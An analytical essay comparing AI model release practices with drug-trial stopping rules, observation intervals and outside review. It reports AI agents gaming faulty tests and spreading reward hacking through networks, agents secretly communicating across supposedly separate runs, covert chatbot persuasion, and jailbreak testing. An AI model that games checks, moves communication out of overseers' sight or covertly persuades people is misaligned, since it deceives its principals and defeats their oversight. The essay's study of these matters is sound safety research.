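In September 2024, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. The committee is separate from the managers who build and sell the models, but its members sit on the company's board. By contrast, the Frontier Risk Council that OpenAI announced in December 2025 is an advisory group, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

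OpenAI's written rules are also hard to use as stopping rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* operates alongside the older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so staff may have to check both to know whether an event requires a halt.

Under the stricter test in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to change the outcome, and if they must answer for failing to do so. Outsiders fail this test at most AI companies because they can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Some governments have begun to claim powers over releases, but these powers vary widely.

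Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish who is responsible for each decision, when the arrangement took effect, and figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also want evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. The Rennes trial is a good argument for testing it. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for responding when a volunteer went to hospital mid-cohort. An unannounced drill on a Sunday evening might have revealed this gap.

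### Should outsiders have the power to halt?

People who have spent months on a product tend to explain warnings away. The Rennes committee dismissed the blurred vision, OpenAI discounted its testers' doubts, and NASA put a crew on Starliner without fully explaining its earlier thruster failures. All three decisions could have been made in good faith, but a reviewer whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch has less reason to make the same mistake.

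Independent reviewers are also less likely to all miss the same danger. Suppose five reviewers can each stop a release, and each has a 60% chance of spotting a real danger. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they share an employer, data and deadlines, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance could be close to 40%. But five vetoes produce more false alarms than one. If each reviewer independently objects to 2% of safe releases, together they will stop nearly 10%.

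An outside body can also halt every company at once. After the death in Rennes, the US Food and Drug Administration put a hold on all clinical studies of FAAH-blocking drugs. AI companies say that none of them can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. A common halt would remove that problem among the companies under the outside body's authority. OpenAI now says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

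The same hold shows how much harm outside power to stop trials can do. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports on a social anxiety trial that was stopped from January to December 2016 because of another company's drug. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* says that researchers later traced the death and injuries in Rennes to BIA 10-2474's effects on other targets, not to blocking FAAH. By then, many of the paused trials would never be completed. The hold was reasonable while nobody knew the cause, but it still harmed patients and researchers.

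Outsiders may also know too little and act too slowly. The French regulator heard about the first hospitalisation three days after the sixth dose, so only people at the trial site could have prevented that dose. Regulators tend to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which can make them too cautious. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that vague commitments may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, since a rigid threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing.

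These objections are much stronger against making outsiders responsible for emergency stops than against giving them a say over restarts, when there is time to examine the evidence. The best arrangement is probably to let several people inside the company, including whoever is on duty at night, impose a short halt without anyone's permission. After a serious event, the company would need an independent panel's agreement to resume, and the panel would have a fixed deadline so that a precaution does not become a year's delay. If the panel cannot decide in time, users can go back to the previous model while the panel asks for more evidence.

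## How AI companies have staged their releases since 2019

Before 2026, AI companies decided for themselves how to stage a release. In 2026, the US government began to influence who got a new model first and for how long.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released four sizes one at a time, measured by number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

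| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Wait before the next size |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 11 weeks |
| May 3 | 355 million | 16 weeks |
| August 20 | 774 million | 11 weeks |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | None |

OpenAI gave a few research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, and the groups studied different risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. The company also looked for real misuse and found no strong evidence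 of any.

In May, OpenAI listed factors that influenced its release decisions, such as how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model and how soon others might build an equivalent. It didn't say what result would make it stop the release. The wait lost much of its value in August, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy.

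Even so, the staged release was a real attempt to learn from each step. Moving from the 774-million-parameter version to the full model raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points, so the smaller version had been a good guide to this risk in the full model.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private. Developers joined a waiting list, which OpenAI ended in November 2021, and needed the company's approval before opening an application to the public.

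### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, under Project Glasswing. The model was very good at finding software flaws, which attackers could use to break into computers. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

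That condition concerned the safeguards, and the partners' experience with the model had little bearing on it. Two months without an incident at a bank's security department would not have shown that a filter could stop criminals. So although the partners were few and went first, they were not sentinel subjects in the medical sense.

Their early access was instead meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A company that wants to give defenders this head start should choose the organisations with the most to protect and give them the model's full abilities. A company running a trial to learn how the public will fare needs early users who resemble the public and a version close to the one it plans to sell. The head start has worked if defenders repair many flaws, while the trial has worked if bad results would have changed the next decision.

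Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic itself judged that the new safeguards were robust enough, and in April it had not set a numerical threshold for them to meet.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump gave the government a place at the start of this sequence in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these steps:

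1. The government measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access.

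Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners. They are often mistaken for a review before public release, as in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

Thirty days is also a maximum, whereas the observation interval in a drug trial is a minimum. If government testers need 40 days to examine a model, the order gives them no right to the last ten. An earlier draft, which the White House withdrew on May 21, reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The president worried that it would put US companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The consultancy BGR Group (2026) says that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

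The order rules out using this framework to create a licence or any other mandatory approval. The framework covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't state what a model must do to pass. It is closer to giving a regulator an early look at the data than to asking for permission.

### Three days of Fable 5

On June 9, with the framework still unwritten, Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the safeguards against cyberattacks lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored Fable's conversations and passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also passed on suspected distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The classifiers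 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days so staff could spot attacks spread over many requests.

Before the launch, Anthropic had concentrated on jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but they found none in more than 1,000 hours. If every hour were an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about one per 330 hours. Users of a popular model could easily spend that many hours on attempts in a day. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

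Some customers, including the payments company Stripe, had tried Fable 5 early. Anthropic then opened it to the public in a single day. The company also planned stages for subscribers, who could use Fable within their normal plans until June 22 and would then have to pay extra. It planned these stages only because it was unsure it would have enough computing capacity, not for safety.

On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. A narrower cutoff would have required a way to tell groups of users apart, which Anthropic had not built for this case.

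The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older models and found that many could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. ABC News quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

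Halting access for a day or two to make that comparison would have been easy to defend, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. No published rule had defined what kind of jailbreak should take a model offline, so neither side could point to a threshold. In October Anthropic proposed one in a draft bill. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Amazon report described nothing close to that. But the proposed threshold is far too high for a short pause, since a drug trial in healthy volunteers must stop after one serious reaction.

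### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. Other partners, including those abroad, had to wait. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That description is too vague to help another developer prepare for a review.

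Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. At exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extremely strong.

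The re-release of Fable 5 partly met the European rule against repeating a dose that triggered a halt, because it had tighter safeguards against the behaviour that caused the halt. But it went to all users at once. Releasing it first to a random tenth of users for a few days would have shown how often the new classifier interrupted ordinary work before it affected everyone.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It has four criteria:

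- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first of these criteria, since weaker models gave the same results. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that is helping cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale could become the basis of a stopping rule, but the June proposal did not include a score at which Anthropic would suspend the model.

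### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

OpenAI had its next model ready while Fable 5 was offline. On June 26 it offered GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller versions to roughly 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited access at the government's request, and argues that this process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

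In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

The preview's stated purpose was to test whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Trusted partners are well suited to testing the second because they can report every blocked request and long delay. OpenAI planned to use their reports to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. Trusted partners can reveal little about misuse, because OpenAI and the government had accepted them for being unlikely to attempt it. To test the safeguards against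 misuse, OpenAI relied on human testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

The group was also small. Even if all 20 customers had used Sol without a serious problem, up to 14% of similar organisations could still have one (the exact 95% upper limit).

OpenAI released the models broadly on July 9, after 13 days (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Accounts differ on who made that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reports that the Department of Commerce approved the launch after further tests by CAISI. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) calls Sol the first American frontier model to clear a federal review. But the White House said the tests were voluntary and OpenAI needed no formal approval, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches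 new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash*.

The order created no power to refuse a release, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, which was a strong reason to accept a voluntary request. No published standard governed the resulting delay. OpenAI had promised wider access "in the coming weeks" but named no test result that would bring it forward or put it off.

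### One model with two levels of safeguards

By November the two-version arrangement had become routine at Anthropic, which launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on November 9. Both are the same underlying model. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Fable is open to all users, while only authorised organisations can use Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations can now apply for access, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In April Anthropic had chosen the partners itself.

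Giving a hospital researcher and an anonymous stranger different help with the same question about a virus is a sensible way to handle dangerous knowledge. But Anthropic released the two versions on the same day, so what happened with one could not affect the decision to release the other. Trusted access here is a permanent arrangement for certain customers, and only the testing before launch served as a trial.

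The safeguards also cover only some of the settings that make up a dose. They limit what Fable will help with, but Anthropic announced no stage in which ordinary users would begin with short tasks or few permissions. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it advertised that the model could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, and customers could use that ability from the first day. A user who gives Fable control of a company's files may lose them through a mistake that misuse classifiers aren't designed to detect.

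Outside review had become more thorough by this time. According to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety report for the 5.2 models includes an assessment of their abilities by METR, an independent evaluator. *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the launch was Anthropic's first since a separate outside report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.

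On November 30 Anthropic announced a broader halt, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve, and some launches have slipped as a result, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. As in April, Anthropic has given a condition for the next step but no figure that would let an outsider check whether it has been met.

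### A wait before AI helps build the next AI

The same announcement included a different kind of stage, which limits one use of a model inside the company. After training a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model in research on building better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require something similar of every frontier developer. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The required wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days and would apply when the new model is much stronger than the last.

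A fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. If a model takes b days to build and developers must then wait w days before using it to help build the next, they can complete 365/(b + w) generations in a year.

| Days to build each model | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 24.3 | 12.6 | 3.5 |

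Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The definition of "much stronger" also matters. If the law applied only to improvements of 10% or more, a company could make eight improvements of 9% each and nearly double a model's ability without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait would prevent this.

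The 14-day wait comes at a good point for observing the model, because a flaw in a model that designs its successors could spread to all of them. To make the wait useful, staff would have to spend it testing the model and extend it if the results were bad. Amodei has called Anthropic's version an experiment and said the wait may get longer.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Competition largely explains the difference. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of training its next generation of models from November to January. The day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its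 Gemini models.

The media scholar Karpf responded to Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that others have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control.

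That is a strong objection to the voluntary 14 days, which Anthropic can shorten whenever it likes. It is weaker against a law that outsiders enforce, and the November plan would involve government agencies or other outsiders in testing. It is still a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the definitions.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt safer habits. Mowshowitz replies that it also makes them race faster, and that a company could set a good example from second place. He supports Amodei's view that a federal law should leave states free to go further and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because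 authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

### The releases scored

The table compares each release with drug trial practices. "Yes" means the practice was in place before access widened, and "partly" means a weaker version was. "None known" means the developer is not known to have published one.

Since 2019, outside review has improved the most and stopping rules the least. GPT-2 had a longer observation interval than any of the 2026 models, although the newer models are far more capable. Only GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol had an early stage intended at least partly to learn from its results.

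| Release | Reason for limiting access | Sentinel group | Observation interval | Stated escalation criteria | Stopping rule | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Learning | Partly: research groups got larger sizes early | Yes: 11 to 16 weeks between sizes | Partly: a list of factors, no thresholds | None known | Partly: university studies |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Head start for defenders | Partly: chosen for their defensive work | Partly: about two months, not fixed beforehand | Partly: strong enough safeguards, no figure | None known | Partly: Anthropic briefed US officials |
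| Fable 5, June 2026 | None at launch, then a government order | Partly: early customers, then everyone | None known | Partly: Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards | None known: the government halted it | Yes: UK AI Security Institute and others |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Head start, then a government order | Partly: existing partners | None known | None known | None known: the government halted it | Yes: CAISI tested safeguards before the wider return of access |
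| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Government request, partly learning | Yes: about 20 customers | Partly: 13 days, not fixed beforehand | None known | None known | Yes: CAISI |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Preventing misuse of Mythos | Partly: testers before launch | None known | None known | Partly: a draft scale for jailbreaks | Yes: METR |

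## Where the comparison with drugs and spacecraft fails

Scoring AI releases against the rules of drug trials makes sense only if those rules suit AI. Some depend on facts about drugs that aren't true of software, and others depend on institutions that don't yet exist for AI.

### What an approval system needs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests, sees the results and can refuse the next step. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator may refuse approval, and the regulator relies on their tests to decide. Drug companies also have a lasting reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they earn more from new drugs than from old ones.

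Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for drugs and ask whether AI meets them:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product with clear limits | A particular molecule | Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| Companies the regulator can identify | One company answers for each drug | The leading developers are known, but many other firms alter and deploy their models |
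| Risks people can measure | Standard tests for known harms, such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests the regulator can see | US trials need the FDA's clearance | Developers are reluctant to share information about their models |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers pay only for recognised treatments | A developer could work in secret or abroad, and thieves could copy a model |

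Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, above all, the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Drug researchers can count liver injuries among thousands of patients, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Red-team tests cover only dangers that people have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

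They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. When the US began regulating drugs nationally in 1906, officials could remove most drugs from sale but could not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Enforcement is still incomplete. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

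Most of these obstacles affect a government veto more than a developer's own staged releases, since a developer knows which model it has built and can see all its own tests. But the lack of well-defined risks affects both. Building up rules slowly is also less reassuring for AI than it was for drugs because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harm might come first.

### Some users want to cause harm

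Volunteers in a drug trial have no reason to make the drug dangerous, but some users of an AI model will work hard to get past its safeguards. Releasing a model first to trusted users, as OpenAI did in its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, reveals little about that risk.

Drug testing partly accounts for misuse. For some drugs that act on the brain, the FDA expects a study in which experienced recreational drug users take the drug and rate how much they like it. AI developers can similarly pay skilled people to attack a model.

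Attackers keep searching until they find a weakness, and then they can share it. Suppose a jailbreak takes an average of 20,000 hours of searching to find. Paid testers who spend 1,000 hours in total have about a 5% chance of finding it. If 10,000 members of the public spend ten hours each, the chance rises to more than 99%. Whoever finds it can post it online for others to use without any skill, so the failure rate that testers measured would be a poor guide to the rate a week later.

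Testers also need to know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The comparison with sentinel dosing fails for deliberate misuse, although early groups of users can still reveal accidents. To find misuse, developers have to pay people to try to misuse the model before release, and keep looking afterwards.

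### Outsiders never agreed to take part

People in a drug trial have consented to the risk, and most of the harm falls on them. An AI agent can harm people who have never heard of the model, as happened in 2026 when AI agents entered organisations' systems.

Drug trials can put outsiders at risk too. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened virus that can spread from vaccinated people to others and, very rarely, regain its ability to paralyse. When researchers in Belgium tested two new versions in 2017, they housed 30 volunteers in a purpose-built container village for 28 days to keep the virus from spreading. They used containment because they could not ask everyone in the city for consent. Rocket launches protect the public in much the same way.

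This difference changes the protocol in three ways. First, a developer has to count outsiders as part of a cohort. If 100 users have agents that each email 50 new people a day, the agents reach up to 70,000 outsiders in two weeks. Second, the developer needs a way to hear from those outsiders. Patients know which drug they took and can report a side effect, but someone who receives a false invoice may not know that an AI sent it. Agents could identify themselves as AI and give an address for complaints. Third, the limit on risk should be stricter for outsiders than for users, because a volunteer may accept a small chance of serious harm for pay or to help science, but nobody can accept it on behalf of a stranger.

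### Some harms need a crowd

Testing people or agents separately cannot reveal a problem that arises from contact between them. Vaid (2026) studied one such problem, AI agents learning to cheat from one another, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents could report the faulty test, or they could break their instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass it. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

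Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating by the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

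That gap alone does not prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours. Other experiments, which changed only what agents saw, are stronger evidence. For GPT-4.1, an older model, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

A simple model shows why small trials can miss this kind of spread. Suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a 30% chance of copying it, and each agent's work reaches two new agents. One cheat leads to 0.6 copies on average, those lead to 0.36 more, and the average total, including the first agent, settles at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 cheating agents. If the work reaches six new agents instead, each cheat leads to 1.8 copies on average, and the number can keep growing until no new agents are left to reach. A developer could test hundreds of small teams without seeing cheating spread widely, then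 cause it to do so by connecting them.

Catching the cheats was not enough to stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better. In networks where the honest agents pointed out the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

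The results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Developers therefore can't tell from these results whether cheating will spread among copies of a new model.

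Agents may also form a network that nobody planned. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal tests communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

The best reply is that researchers can test groups as well as individuals. Vaccine researchers sometimes assign whole villages to a vaccine or a placebo to measure effects that pass between people. An AI developer can similarly use a whole network of agents as its sentinel and treat the number of connected agents as another part of the dose.

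This does not help with effects that are tiny in each person but matter across a population. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 registered US voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

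The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. A finer measure of attitudes showed a small shift from the covert arguments, but the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no shift.

This is fairly reassuring about covert persuasion. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. But a one-point shift among ten million voters would change 100,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues point out that effects this small could matter in a close election. Reliably detecting a one-point shift would take about 37,000 people in a study of the same design, because the margin of error would need to be almost four times smaller and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.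 No early cohort is likely to be that large or to include a comparison group.

A developer can look for the cause of the harm instead. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for a change in slant. Drug regulators use a similar shortcut when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Small cohorts will miss harms like covert persuasion, so a developer needs audits and monitoring of the whole population.

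### Every copy can fail together

People's bodies differ, so a drug that seriously harms some patients usually spares many others. Copies of a model are identical, so one fault can affect all of them on the same day, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024.

Two faults can cause the same average harm even though one is much harder to detect in a pilot. Suppose the first gives each copy of a model an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A million copies will produce about 1,000 failures, and a pilot with 3,000 copies has a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Suppose the second makes every copy fail at once if some outside event occurs, such as a change to a popular website, and the chance of that event is 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1,000 failures, but either no copies fail or all million do. Unless the event happens during the pilot,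 even 300,000 copies will not reveal the fault.

Spacecraft of the same design also share faults, and builders ground all of them until engineers find the cause. Identical copies of an AI model have an advantage: once an engineer can reproduce a fault in one copy, the others usually don't need separate investigations, and one repair can fix them all. Drug researchers who find a harm in a few patients may spend years working out why the others weren't harmed.

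The protocol therefore needs to vary the conditions as well as add users. Engineers can run copies of the model with the clock set forward, websites down or other software missing. A developer can also leave some customers on the previous model after general release. If a tenth of a hospital chain's sites still use the old model, a fault in the new one won't stop work everywhere. Keeping the old model running costs money and delays the better model for some users, so it makes most sense for hospitals, banks and power companies.

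### Nobody can recall open weights

Every practice borrowed from drug trials depends on someone being able to stop the exposure, and nobody can do that once a developer publishes a model's weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI came closest to a staged approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. People could download them that day from the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do.

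*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. In each task, the model received a hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had to take control of the program. A version trained with the hacking material succeeded in 90.5% of tasks within three attempts. The released version succeeded in 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 in only 33.3%. The released version therefore kept about nine-tenths of the ability that Moonshot was trying to limit.

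Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a reasonable principle for deciding when to publish, but, as Maier notes, outsiders cannot check the comparison because it rests on Moonshot's internal test. A closed model's developer can also block dangerous requests and cut off attackers, so the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can run privately.

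A developer could complete every stage first and publish the weights last. That would catch ordinary faults, but 12 days is short. If half of the remaining hidden harms appear every 30 days, only about 24% will have appeared by then. Early users also have a different product, because they use the model with the company's filters and monitoring, whereas someone with the weights can remove safeguards quickly, as Forkast warned about Kimi K3. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so few people can run it at home, but a criminal group could rent the computers.

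Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it beforehand. The comparison with trials fails when a developer publishes open weights, because publication cannot be undone. Before publishing, the developer should have its own red team remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harm, and should base the decision on what the altered model can do. If the altered model is too dangerous, publication is unsafe however many API users have been satisfied with the original.

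### The product changes during the trial

A drug stays the same molecule from its first trial to its sale, a process that takes more than eight years on average. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If it had put Fable 5 through a phase 1 trial of average length, the trial would still have had more than a year left when Fable 5.2 came out.

When drug companies change how they manufacture a drug, they have to show that the new batches are comparable to the old ones. If laboratory tests aren't enough to show this, they may need another study in people. AI developers can likewise freeze a model during each stage, compare every update with the previous version, and return to a more limited release when the two behave differently.

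Developers must also decide how much weight to give evidence collected before a model update. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 independent, trouble-free sessions a month, updates the model every month, and halves the weight of earlier evidence after each update. The weighted total can never exceed 10,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), or 20,000 sessions. By the rule of three, the developer can never rule out a harm that occurs less often than about once in 6,700 sessions. If the model stayed the same, a year's sessions would lower that limit to one in 40,000.

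Frequent updates therefore make it impossible to rule out rare harms by counting sessions, however long the developer waits. The developer can update less often, or make smaller changes that justify giving old evidence more weight. A 90% weight would raise the maximum to 100,000 sessions. The developer should base the weight on a test, such as giving the old and new versions the same 10,000 tasks and checking how often their actions differ.

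Changes by customers are harder to handle. A bank may connect the model to its payment system a month after the last stage ended, and the developer may not know. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can require approval before customers connect the most dangerous tools. The comparison still holds with this change to the protocol, but the approval requirement only works while the developer controls access.

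### Waiting has costs

Delaying a release keeps a useful model from people it would help, and a rival may release a similar one in the meantime. Drug trials also delay treatments that would help people. In the 1980s, people with AIDS protested that they were dying while the FDA waited for evidence, and the agency created faster routes to approval.

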